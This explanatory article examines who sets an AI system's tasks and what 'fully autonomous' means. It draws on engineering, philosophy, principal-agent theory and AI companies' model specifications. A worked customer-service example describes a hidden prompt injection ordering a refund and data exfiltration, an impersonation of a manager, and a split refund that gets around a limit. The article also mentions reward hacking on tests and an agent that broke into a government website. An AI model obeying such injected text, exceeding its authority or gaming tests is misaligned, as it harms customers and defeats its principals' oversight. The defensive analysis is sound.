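# Who sets an AI system's tasks, and whether a system can be fully autonomous

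## What automatic, autonomous and fully autonomous mean

An autonomous system, in the usual engineering sense, is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person guiding each step. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, some weapons and a growing number of artificial intelligence (AI) programs that write software or run errands online. Each gets its task, the means it may use and the limits it must keep to from some source, and people disagree about whether an AI system could ever do without one. They disagree partly about what machines can do and partly about what people should let them do, but a fair amount of the disagreement arises because they use the word "autonomous" differently. *Autonomy*, a short guide published by the University of Queensland's law school in 2020, warns that participants in debates over regulation talk past each other because they hold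 different views of what autonomy is.

### Thermostat, lift and car

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls below a chosen temperature and off when it rises above it. A lift does more, since it has to put several calls in order and hold its doors when something blocks them, but its designers still worked out in advance what it would do in each case. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Autonomous Systems* (2009) uses the lift as its example of an automatic system, one that carries out fixed functions without an operator. The absence of a human at the controls therefore can't be what separates an autonomous machine from an automatic one.

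Engineers usually distinguish automatic from autonomous systems by how much the designers had to foresee. IEEE's overview *Autonomous Systems* describes an automatic system as one that runs a fixed sequence and responds correctly only when conditions match the scenario its programmers had in mind. An autonomous system tracks its own state and surroundings and adjusts its actions to stay on course for its goal. Taken literally, this distinction doesn't quite fit a thermostat, which also adjusts to its surroundings but does so by a fixed rule that links readings to only two responses.

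Murphy (2019), in *Automation and Autonomy*, the teaching slides for a robotics textbook, draws the same line using two assumptions about the world. Under the closed-world assumption, the designers know everything relevant beforehand and can model it. This suits a factory robot, whose workspace never changes and whose parts arrive in the correct position, so it may need no external sensors. Under the open-world assumption, any model is only partly right and nobody can predict where it will be wrong, so the robot has to sense what is going on and make new plans. A robot on Mars has to do this without waiting for advice, because signals take too long to reach Earth and come back. Better software isn't always enough to make a factory robot autonomous, since the robot may have no room or power supply for the sensors it would need.

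A self-driving car operates in an open world. ABB, a maker of industrial automation, says the car's software has to cope with pedestrians, odd road layouts, weather, erratic drivers, and objects its programmers may not have anticipated. No one could write a response for every combination. According to Robohub, most self-driving cars instead keep an internal map, search a set of possible paths for the best one that avoids the obstacles, and turn that path into commands for the steering and brakes. Engineers supply the method for comparing paths, and the software uses it to choose one on the road.

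The car does not compare possible destinations. IEEE's definition refers to "assigned objectives", and Murphy writes that a robot may replan repeatedly but "cannot go beyond what it was programmed to do". On the engineering view, this does not make the car less autonomous, because autonomy does not concern the choice of destination.

Even so, the line between automatic and autonomous is not sharp. The Royal Academy of Engineering places both on a continuum, and Murphy treats the difference as a blend of several features, so one machine can be closer to automation in its actions and closer to autonomy in its planning. Some writers use "autonomous" so broadly that it excludes almost nothing. *Autonomy*, a review by Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) of how artificial life researchers used the term, describes one author who applied it to a remotely controlled Mars explorer and elsewhere gave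 humans and thermostats as examples of the same kind of agent.

### Following a law and making one

In *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, the robotics researcher Tim Smithers (1997) complained that engineers used "autonomous" for distinctions that other terms already marked better. He argued that biology, philosophy, ethics and law all shared a more demanding idea of autonomy, which was making one's own law. He wanted machines that were "self-law making, not just self-regulating". On this stricter distinction, an automatic system regulates itself by rules it was given, while an autonomous system also makes those rules.

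The thermostat is automatic, since somebody else chose both the temperature and the rule for keeping to it. Engineers call the self-driving car autonomous because of how it handles surprises, but by Smithers's test it seems automatic, at least if its makers supplied both its objective and its way of ranking paths. It is harder to say how far a rule that a machine has learned from data counts as its own. Smithers held that no robot built by then had passed his test.

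Smithers wanted such robots because the places where people live and work are stable on the large scale but unpredictable in detail. Anything moving about in them keeps meeting new situations, and he argued that only a self-law-making agent could deal with this effectively. Driverless taxis are some evidence against him, since they carry passengers through city traffic while pursuing objectives that other people chose. Even if his prediction failed, his conceptual point stands. He had earlier used a less strict definition. Froese and colleagues quote a 1992 text of his in which a system counts as autonomous if it achieves particular tasks reliably and robustly in a real environment, which is an engineering standard. Others in the field also looked beyond engineering for a standard. Steels (1995), in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, took one from biology and tied intelligence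 to whether a system's behaviour contributes to its own maintenance.

The etymology of "autonomy" supports Smithers's view. The word combines the Greek *autos*, "self", and *nomos*, "law". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) records that the Greeks first applied it to city-states, which were autonomous if they had the authority to make their own laws and run their own affairs independently of any foreign power. Calling a single person autonomous was a reproach. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Autonomy* gives the example of Sophocles's Antigone, whom the chorus calls *autonomos* because she has put her own judgement above the laws of the city.

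In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant made autonomy a property of the will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes his description of an autonomous will as "a law unto itself". Letting desires or feelings determine one's actions is heteronomy, or rule by something else, because Kant regarded them as external to the will's lawgiving, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

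Murphy points out that "self-governing" in robotics comes from a mechanical tradition. Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a chapter written for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, gives the example of the Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine. The governor holds the engine to a speed that somebody else chose. When a philosopher and an engineer both say that a machine governs itself, the philosopher may well mean self-government like a city's, while the engineer means automatic regulation like the Watt governor's.

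### Principals, tasks and goals

A *principal* is a person or body that a system acts for and that may direct and restrict it. A system can have several principals at once, and they can want different things. A *task* is what a principal asks the system to bring about, and a *restriction* is a limit on the means, access or actions the system may use to do it. For example, "summarise these contracts" is a task, and "don't send them outside the company" is a restriction. Lifting that restriction would allow the system to send the contracts outside the company, but wouldn't give it a new task.

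A *final goal* is what an agent seeks for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it seeks because it serves another goal. Someone who saves money to buy a piano so that she can play it has two instrumental goals, saving the money and getting the piano, and perhaps one final goal, playing. If a friend gives her a piano, she no longer has that reason to save, but she still wants to play. The word "final" describes a goal's place in this chain, not where the goal came from. A person may have picked up a love of music from her parents, and a machine's designers may have built in its final goal.

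Froese and colleagues advise reading "goal", "purpose" and "agenda" in much of the robotics literature as rather loose metaphors. For a route planner, "goal" need only mean the outcome its software uses to rank possible paths.

An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to tools, which plans and acts over many steps toward a goal. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text in reply to text. On its own it can only produce text, so to turn it into an agent, a developer adds written instructions, which set out the task and often some restrictions, and tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a program for running code. Ordinary software connects these in a loop. The model produces a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next request based on that result.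 The loop continues until the model produces a final answer, a budget of time or money runs out, or a person stops it.

A developer can restrict an agent in two ways. They can write "make no purchases" into the instructions, which works to the extent that the model complies, or leave out the payment tool, which blocks that route to a purchase whatever the model produces. Training may also steer an agent by giving the model a *trained-in goal*, a tendency to pursue some outcome, whether or not anyone intended the model to have it. For instance, if developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model may come to pursue passing tests by any available means, including ones that don't improve the code.

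### Four senses of "fully autonomous"

People who say "fully autonomous" are often discussing different properties. The Royal Academy of Engineering uses it for the far end of a scale of decreasing human intervention. Wheeler holds that a fully autonomous agent must be able to form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience, and that self-driving cars are autonomous only in the milder sense that people cede some control to them. Froese and colleagues cite a design principle that autonomous agents should function "without human intervention, supervision, or instruction". This conflates a machine that nobody interrupts with one that nobody watches and one that nobody has told what to do.

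Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine autonomy, partly because these systems operate within pre-programmed objectives. The IEEE's definition assumes that somebody else assigns the objectives, so a car could be autonomous by that definition and still lack genuine autonomy in their sense.

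There are four senses to keep apart:

1. *Operational autonomy*, when it is complete: the system can carry out a task without human intervention while it runs.
2. *Freedom from a principal*: nobody keeps authority to direct the system or withdraw its task.
3. *Goal autonomy*: the system can set and revise its own final goals.
4. *Self-creation*: the system is the source of its own existence and first goals.

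With a driverless taxi, the rider sets the destination, the company sets the service area, the law sets the speed limit, and the car picks the lane.

A driverless taxi has complete operational autonomy on a trip if nobody steers or brakes during the ride and no remote employee has to help it around a parked fire engine. The rider's choice of address doesn't reduce that autonomy, because it sets the task without intervening in it. A small service area doesn't reduce it either, and only limits the range of tasks. But a claim of complete autonomy has to specify the job, since people may still do other work the system needs. The University of Queensland's guide gives the example of an aircraft that taxis, takes off, navigates and lands by itself while people load, refuel and maintain it. The driverless taxi likewise needs someone to clean its seats. Engineers grade operational autonomy by levels,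 depending on how much they hand over to the system, and even a car at the top level depends on people. As the Royal Academy of Engineering puts it, "There will always be humans in the chain", even where it is unclear which of them should answer for an injury.

The same car is not free from a principal. It has at least two, since the rider can end the trip and the company can recall the car. (The legislature isn't one, because it restricts the car but the car doesn't drive on its behalf.) Suppose the company went out of business overnight and its cars kept circling the district, waiting for bookings. If no creditor, court or public authority had the right to take charge of them, the cars would be free from a principal, even though their goals hadn't changed. In practice somebody would have that right, so the condition is hard to meet. A broken radio link would not be enough, because a company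 whose recall signal fails to get through has lost control of its car but still has authority over it. The Royal Academy of Engineering asks whether engineers should ever build systems that no operator can shut down, given that operators panic and sometimes choose badly. Even a taxi built like that would have a principal, as long as the company could decide not to send it out the next morning.

Goal autonomy is the kind of autonomy people most often attribute to the car without good reason. The car picks its lane and perhaps its route, and it may head for a charger before the battery runs low, but these are all instrumental goals. If the software has a final goal in any sense, it is something like completing its assigned trips safely and promptly, and its engineers gave it that goal. A taxi with goal autonomy could stop carrying passengers to pursue something else it had come to value. Whether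 any machine could have goal autonomy is disputed, but having it would not by itself free the car from its principals, since a human taxi driver has her own final goals and still has an employer.

Self-creation is a much stricter requirement. The taxi left the factory with its first objectives already set. It would fail the requirement even if it later rewrote its own planning software or if robots assembled the next model, because the process would still have started from things people made. Human beings fail it too, since none of them brought themselves into existence or chose the wants they began life with. Anyone who denies full autonomy to AI on this ground alone must therefore deny it to humans as well. Bächle, in *The age of machine autonomy?*, takes a related thought further and, following Bradshaw and colleagues, calls the phrase "autonomous systems" a misnomer, on the ground that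 no entity, human or machine, is fully self-sufficient or fully self-directed.

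## The view that people always supply the task

Many engineers and computer scientists hold that no machine is fully autonomous, because people supply its purpose, the means it works with and its limits. The idea is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Her remark was about where the orders came from, and she still thought the engine might one day compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could work on.

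Alan Turing replied to several versions of what he called Lady Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). One version is that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought that people who denied this were assuming that anyone who knows a fact also sees at once everything that follows from it. But a programmer can know every instruction in a program and still have little idea what it will produce.

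Turing also proposed building a machine that would start out like a child's mind and learn from rewards and punishments. The procedure for learning would stay fixed, and learning would change only other, temporary rules. He used this distinction to explain how a machine could learn even though its rules are supposed to describe how it will behave whatever happens to it, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. He added that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine.

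All this counts against Lovelace's remark if she meant that a machine can't produce anything its makers didn't foresee. It is a weaker objection to her point about orders, because in Turing's scheme a person still decides what to reward.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. He objected mainly to the conclusion people drew from this belief, that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can interfere or change its policy whenever they like.

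His main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts) on IBM computers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up several factors, such as pieces gained and the mobility of the pieces, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the weight is 5 for pieces and 1 for mobility. A move that gives up one piece for four points of mobility then scores −5 + 4 = −1, and the program chooses a quiet move that scores 0 instead. A program that learns also uses the record of past games to look for the weights that best fit the games it won. If it lowers the weight for pieces to 3, the same sacrifice scores −3 + 4 = +1, and the program now makes it, although nobody told it to do so or chose the number 3.

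Wiener reported that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could clearly beat the person who programmed them. He concluded that their maker no longer had "completely effective control" of them.

Wiener granted that people may be able, in principle, to understand anything a machine does, but argued that they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished. If it works faster than they can follow, they may have a way to stop it but not know in time that they should. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the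 country. He wrote that people who use a machine they can't interrupt in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply.

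Samuel then had to explain why machines seem to have intentions. He divided these into intentions the programmer specified in advance and "subsidiary intentions", which the machine derives from them by rules the programmer also specified. In a checkers program, winning would be in the first group and getting a piece to the far side of the board in the second. This is roughly the distinction between final and instrumental goals. Samuel claimed that both kinds come from the programmer, and that a machine can do nothing until somebody has instructed it how to proceed. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

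The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Wiener assumed in his warning that people put the purpose into the machine, and the factory and the war machine can both do their damage without a will. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes a 1952 paper in which Wiener himself denied that the danger lay in an independent will and called it "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". In an interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener attributed the danger of machines getting the upper hand to intellectual laziness.

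Samuel's reply applies to another of Wiener's comparisons, between machines and slaves. Wiener wrote that slaveholders want their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that a slave can't be completely both. He expected a similar conflict as machines improved. But a slave resists or manipulates his master because he has wishes of his own, and Samuel denied that machines have any. For the comparison to hold, Wiener would have needed to show how getting better at carrying out one purpose gives a machine a different one. The checkers program doesn't show this, since it got better at winning, which is what its programmer wanted.

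Looking back in 1981, Samuel called Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He may have been right about the first two decades, but by his own account people had used computers in that time mainly to store and process information. Experience with those uses is weak evidence about machines that act for long periods without anyone checking each step.

### Supervision and delegation

Later engineers moved the argument from the machine's lack of a will to the human organisation around it. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board advised the US Department of Defense on drones and other unmanned vehicles. It defined a system as having autonomy when it can perform some action automatically or govern itself "within programmed boundaries". According to the board, human operators supervise every autonomous system at some level, and the software embodies the limits designers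 have set on what they delegate to it. The board insisted on this because it thought the department was making too little use of autonomy. It thought this was partly because the word made some military leaders picture computers taking uncontrolled action.

The board also gave a theoretical argument based on Herbert Simon's principle of bounded rationality. What a program or robot does depends on the information it has, the time it has to compute and the limitations of its algorithms. The board concluded from this that designers fix how independent an unmanned vehicle is. This doesn't quite follow, because although designers choose the algorithms and the processor, much of the vehicle's information comes from its surroundings, and if it can learn, that information may change how it behaves later. People also have limited information, time and methods of reasoning, but those limits don't imply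 that a designer fixed how independent they are.

The claim about supervision is stronger, and the board illustrates it best when it says there are no fully autonomous systems "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers". A soldier may spend days out of contact and make many decisions alone, but somebody gave her the mission and can call it off. The comparison works well for authority but badly for goals, because soldiers have many goals of their own and occasionally desert to pursue them. If machines resemble soldiers in this respect, they could be under command and still have goals that no commander gave them.

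The Defense Science Board also accepts that a machine can finish a job unaided. It describes degrees of satellite autonomy up to "full autonomy", in which software can carry out all of its functions without an operator. It lists automatic return to base after a loss of communications as a proven ability of unmanned vehicles. Nobody can intervene in the flight until contact resumes, although people decided beforehand that the aircraft should return.

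*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), written partly in response to the board's study, distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. *Self-sufficiency* is an entity's ability to take care of itself, as when someone can live independently. *Self-directedness* is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other. The early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but a sizeable team of engineers managed them closely because a mistake would have been so costly. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine act freely in situations it can't handle.

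The distinction between what a machine can do and what people permit it to do helps answer the question of who supplies the task. A machine can become more capable without being permitted to do more. Bradshaw and colleagues add that only people are held responsible for the results and only people decide how to delegate authority to machines, so on their account a machine that runs for a year without interruption does so because somebody decided to let it.

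Their reason for calling "autonomous system" a misnomer is less convincing. They point out that no machine or person is competent at every task in every situation. A household thermostat isn't built for an Antarctic winter, and a US Navy SEAL relies on his team and on the wider mission. But their argument requires a fully autonomous system to be competent at everything and depend on nobody, which is more than most people mean by the term. A driverless taxi can have complete operational autonomy on a city trip even if it couldn't operate in Antarctica.

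Neither of the two dimensions covers where a machine's goals come from. Bradshaw and colleagues mention that Michael Luck and others wanted to make generating one's own goals the defining feature of autonomy, but they treat this as a belief about self-sufficiency. A machine can be self-sufficient without generating its own goals. A rover might repair itself, find its own power and run for decades while doing only the survey its operators assigned.

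Loris Degioanni gave a version of this view for AI agents in 2026. In Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*, he argues that an agent's autonomy begins with the tasks, credentials, tools and access that people give it, and ends with the guardrails they put around it. In his account, people set the goals and the agent decides how to reach them. He thinks much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in blanks that people left in their instructions. Live Science had asked him about cases such as an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website while researching public healthcare spending.

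Degioanni is the founder and chief technology officer of Sysdig, which sells security software, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that safety depends on access, monitoring and guardrails. His account of how people set up an agent is still accurate. But there is some tension in his position, because he also told Live Science that anyone trying to contain agents must increasingly assume that the agents will try to operate beyond their guardrails. If so, an agent may do more than its guardrails permit.

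### Whether the first task settles the rest

In its most ambitious form, which is close to Samuel's, the view rests on two premises. The first is that people give every machine its original purpose, means and limits. The second is that the machine derives whatever else it seeks from these, using rules that people also supplied. The conclusion is that people intended everything the machine seeks.

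The first premise is hard to fault for any machine in use today. Even if an agent writes tasks for other agents, somebody trained the model, connected the tools and pays for the computers. The weak point is the word "derives" in the second premise. The mountain of unsaleable bottles in Wiener's story followed from the owner's intention to maximize production, but he didn't intend it. Turing's remark about knowledge also applies to intentions. A person can intend something without intending all its consequences, because he hasn't seen them all. Samuel's exception for malfunctions doesn't cover this case, since every machine in the factory worked as designed.

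A defender of the view can reply that the factory pursued only the objective its owner gave it, and that only the side effects were unintended. This is a good reply when somebody has written the objective down. It also applies to the checkers program, whose learning procedure scored the weights by how well they fitted won games, so whatever the program learned still served the aim of winning.

The reply is weaker for goals that a system acquires in training, because nobody writes these down and training can produce goals that nobody asked for. People would still have caused such a goal, since they built the model, chose the data and set the rewards, but nobody would have intended it. The facts that Samuel, the Defense Science Board and Degioanni cite mostly show that people cause a system's goals, not that they intend them.

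Degioanni's point about blanks deals with part of this problem. If someone asks an agent for a report without saying which sources it may use, the agent has to fill that blank, and the person who left it shares the blame for the result. But if an agent broke a restriction that its instructions stated clearly, there would be no blank to fill. One could still say that the developers failed to make the restriction effective, but that would again show that people caused the behaviour, not that they wanted it.

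Samuel's choice between magic and a mechanical humanity also leaves out a possibility. A machine can pursue something its makers didn't intend because of an ordinary cause, such as a poorly chosen reward, and this requires no particular view of the human will. Samuel may still be right that such a machine has no will of its own, since it can have an unintended goal without having chosen it, as a person can have a phobia without choosing it.

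The view therefore has very different implications for the four senses of "fully autonomous". It rules out *self-creation* for any system whose existence and first goals came from people, even if other AI systems helped build it.

The view that people always supply the task doesn't rule out *operational autonomy*, because setting a task, as the taxi's rider does, isn't intervening in it. Supervising it doesn't have to involve intervening either. If a supervisor watches the whole job and never needs to step in, the system has completed it without help.

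If people supervise every autonomous system at some level, as the Defense Science Board holds, then no existing system has *freedom from a principal*. But this is a claim about current practice, and it doesn't follow from people having supplied the original task. Whoever gave a machine its task may later give up the authority to withdraw the task, or cease to exist without a successor. Wiener's cases aren't examples of this freedom, since the factory owner keeps his authority throughout but learns too late that he should use it.

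The view's conclusion about *goal autonomy* goes further than its argument supports. Samuel asserted, in effect, that every later goal is only a means to the purpose people supplied, which would mean that no machine could set or revise its final goals. But this doesn't follow from the fact that the first purpose came from people. Depending on how a system works, it might have some capacity to revise the purpose its makers gave it. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) stresses human delegation without ruling this out. It cites Bradshaw and colleagues and repeats that no machine and no person is truly autonomous in the strict sense, yet its table of projected capabilities lists "goal definition" among those that may become available in the long term. The entry could refer to final goals or only to choosing objectives within a commander's mission, which would be instrumental.

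## The view that autonomy is authority granted by degrees

Whoever gives a task can also decide how much freedom to allow in carrying it out. A manager may require a new employee to get approval for every purchase, let him spend up to £500 without approval after six months, and go back to requiring approval for everything after a costly mistake. On the day his limit rises, the employee has more permission, but he has the same abilities and wants the same things as the day before.

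Some researchers think of machine autonomy as authority that a principal grants, widens and withdraws. They care less about where a machine's goals first came from than about who may change them now. They can therefore accept that people give every machine its first task and still hold that a machine could one day have no principal.

### Why instructions are never complete

In economics, a principal is a party that relies on another, the agent, to act for it, as shareholders rely on a manager or a patient relies on a doctor. The agent may want different things from the principal and usually knows more about the work, so the principal often can't tell whether a poor result came from laziness or bad luck. She can check up on the agent or tie his pay to results, but both cost money and neither removes the problem. More detailed instructions don't remove it either, because nobody can foresee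 every situation, listing even the foreseeable ones would take too long, and someone has to interpret the instructions in cases the writer didn't have in mind. Even the most careful principal therefore leaves some decisions to the agent.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents with two changes. The paper, from the company Wyrde AI, is theoretical and reports no experiments. First, an AI agent can depart from what its principal wanted without having any interests of its own, for example because its developers described the objective badly or because its memory is out of date. Someone who agrees with Samuel that machines have no will can therefore still use the theory. Second, an AI agent may keep learning after it has received its authority, so it may not behave in June as it did when its principal tested it in January.

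Ferreira measures the damage as the difference between two values, both judged by what the principal authorised. If the best action open to the agent was worth 10 by that standard and the agent took one worth 7, the "agency loss" is 3. He counts actions outside the agent's authority separately, as violations. Otherwise, an agent that broke a restriction and happened to please its principal could show a negative loss, as if it had done better than the best it was allowed to do.

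### Who may instruct an AI agent

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes two AI companies' definitions of agents, neither of which mentions choosing the tasks. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and a definition from Anthropic stresses the model's control over how it accomplishes tasks.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, sets out who may give them tasks. It calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". The core of the document is a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule in the document and every instruction a model receives has a level of authority, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

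OpenAI's hard rules rank highest, and neither developers nor users can override them. Most prohibit behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the chain of command. The instructions of developers (the people and businesses that build products on the model) come next, followed by those of users. OpenAI also writes defaults for cases where nobody has stated a preference. A user can change the default tone just by the way she writes, but has to ask explicitly before the model drops its default of being truthful and objective. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the order in an earlier version as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models likewise ranks Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then users.

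In its explanation, OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions for everyone who uses them. OpenAI therefore wants models to follow the chain of command even where some people would disagree with the result.

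OpenAI also rejects the idea that a clever enough model could work out the right behaviour from a short goal such as "be helpful and safe". Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success can be tested objectively, but it doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values. The written rules still have the problem economists describe. OpenAI compares them to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings to fill it out. The company keeps revising the text. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update of 18 August 2026 mainly concerned teenagers, false premises in users' questions and clarity about what a model can and can't do.

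### A retailer's service agent

Suppose an online shop builds a customer service agent on an OpenAI model. In OpenAI's terms, the shop is the developer and its customers are users. The agent can look up orders, open web pages and issue refunds. In its instructions, the shop allows the agent to refund up to £50 by itself and tells it to pass anything larger to staff.

A customer who is angry with his neighbour asks how to make a poisonous gas from the shop's cleaning products. OpenAI's hard rules determine the answer, and the shop can't change it.

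The customer then asks for his money back on an £80 food mixer that arrived broken. The shop's limit takes priority over his request, so the agent should pass the case to staff. Within that limit, the agent should still follow his instructions. If the shop offers both a refund and a replacement, he chooses between them, and if he wants short, blunt answers, he should get them, because tone is only a default. He might just type "sort it out". Ferreira counts even an open request like "Handle this" as a real instruction, because it obliges the agent to do something, though it doesn't specify what.

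Now the customer suggests two refunds of £40. Each is under the limit, and the shop didn't think to forbid splitting a refund. But the shop obviously set the limit so that staff would see large refunds. OpenAI wants models to follow the spirit of higher-ranking instructions as well as the letter, so the agent should decline. To do that, it has to infer the shop's intent, which the rule doesn't fully state.

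The customer tries again, claiming to be the shop's regional manager and saying the limit is now £500. On Ferreira's account, a message is a command only if it comes from someone with authority over the agent and tells the agent to act now. The system must authenticate the sender rather than infer authority from the message's content. A claim typed into the customer chat doesn't authenticate the sender, even if it is true.

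The agent opens the courier's tracking page to check whether the mixer is on its way back. Somebody has hidden a line there, in white letters on a white background, telling support agents to refund the whole order and send the customer's address to an outside mailbox. The line is worded as an order, but it has no authority because nobody with authority over the agent wrote it. Ferreira would have the agent treat it as evidence, in this case of a scam. The delivery date on the same page is also evidence, and the agent can use it.

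The service agent may then hand part of the work to another agent, such as one that books collections and can issue refunds. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so the service agent is the second agent's user. The shop remains the principal behind both. Under Ferreira's rule for such chains, authority can shrink from one link to the next but can't grow. Let *P* be the set of actions the shop permits the service agent, *D* the actions the service agent passes on, and *Q* those the second agent may perform. Then *Q* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *P*, meaning the second agent may perform only actions the service agent passes on, and the service agent may pass on only actions the shop permits it. An £80 refund isn't in *P*, so the service agent can't authorise the second agent to issue one.

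If a courier runs the second agent and forbids Sunday collections, that limit applies too, because an action is allowed only when every party with a binding limit permits it. If the second agent replies that the full refund should go out at once, its reply is only information, because the second agent has no authority over the agent that gave it the work.

Preferences are harder to combine than limits. The shop might prefer to send a new mixer while the customer prefers the money, and the overlap between what they each permit doesn't settle which to choose. Ferreira asks for an explicit rule for such conflicts but leaves open which rules would be legitimate. OpenAI ranks the parties, which settles the conflict but doesn't show that the shop ought to win.

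### Levels of autonomy

The shop gave its agent some freedom over small refunds and less over large ones. Engineers have tried for decades to put such differences on a scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known early scale, which has ten levels, in a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, a person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to execute. In the middle, the computer suggests what to do and may act once a person approves. At the highest level, the computer decides whether to do the job, does it if so, and decides whether to tell anyone.

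Feng and colleagues based their scale for AI agents on what is left for the user to do. In their example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the model, its tools and the computer stay the same at every level.

| Level | The user's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. |
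| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, asking for advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take control. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work, and the user's part is to give or refuse approval. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does the work while the user watches. |

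Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because the same agent could work at any of these levels. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent that can only do arithmetic might run unattended all day, while one with a browser, files and a code editor might stop for approval before every step. By their definition, the arithmetic agent has more autonomy, although it can do far less.

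Feng and colleagues are right that developers can hold a capable agent back, as NASA did with its early Mars rovers. Their claim is weaker for less capable agents. If an agent designed to run without help gets stuck every ten minutes, it has permission to work alone but lacks the operational autonomy to do so. They reply that a weak agent can still work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. That is true, but it means that an agent's capability limits the tasks for which developers can choose its level of autonomy.

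The user's actual role can also differ from the one in the design. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. An approver who doesn't realise the agent is waiting for her isn't usefully supervising it.

A single level may also be too coarse for a system that does many things. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) instead grades an agent's individual actions. Its example is a hypothetical system that prepares patients to leave hospital. The system may read charts and compare lists of medicines without review. It may also draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. It may never sign a discharge order or send instructions to a patient, even if someone tells it to. One system can therefore have complete operational autonomy in comparing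 lists and none in signing orders.

Arora and colleagues also want the hospital to decide beforehand when this authority ends. In their example, the system has to stop if information is still missing from a chart after two hours, or if a clinician overrides it. They point out that letting an agent "keep trying" is itself a decision, and that teams often fail to make it. A clinician has to resolve any conflict between the part of the system that checks medicines and the part that deals with insurers. After an upgrade to the underlying model, the hospital has to test all the boundaries again, so that trust in the old model doesn't automatically carry over to the new one. Retesting is a sensible response to Ferreira's worry about agents that change after receiving their authority, but gradual learning between upgrades would need some other check.

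The principal can also decide to grant an agent no authority. Arora and colleagues would require a team to state in advance what improvement would justify using an agent, such as a 20% reduction in discharge delays over 90 patients. In their other example, a tool for reviewing computer code, the steps are predictable and the likely gain is small, so they recommend a simpler program. They developed the method with advice from two experienced practitioners and haven't yet tested it on working systems.

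### Autonomy without a mandate

Granting an agent more authority does not remove its principal. An agent whose user only observes is still working on that user's request, and a principal who has extended an agent's authority ten times can still revoke it. To free the agent, she would have to give up her own authority over it, which is different from granting the agent more.

Ferreira defines a *mandate* as a record of what an agent may do on a principal's behalf, which the principal created by authorising the agent and can revoke. For him, an agent is delegated if somebody holds an operative mandate over it and autonomous if nobody does, wherever its goals came from. An autonomous agent may have generated its goals, had them since its creation, or received them from someone who kept no authority over what it did with them.

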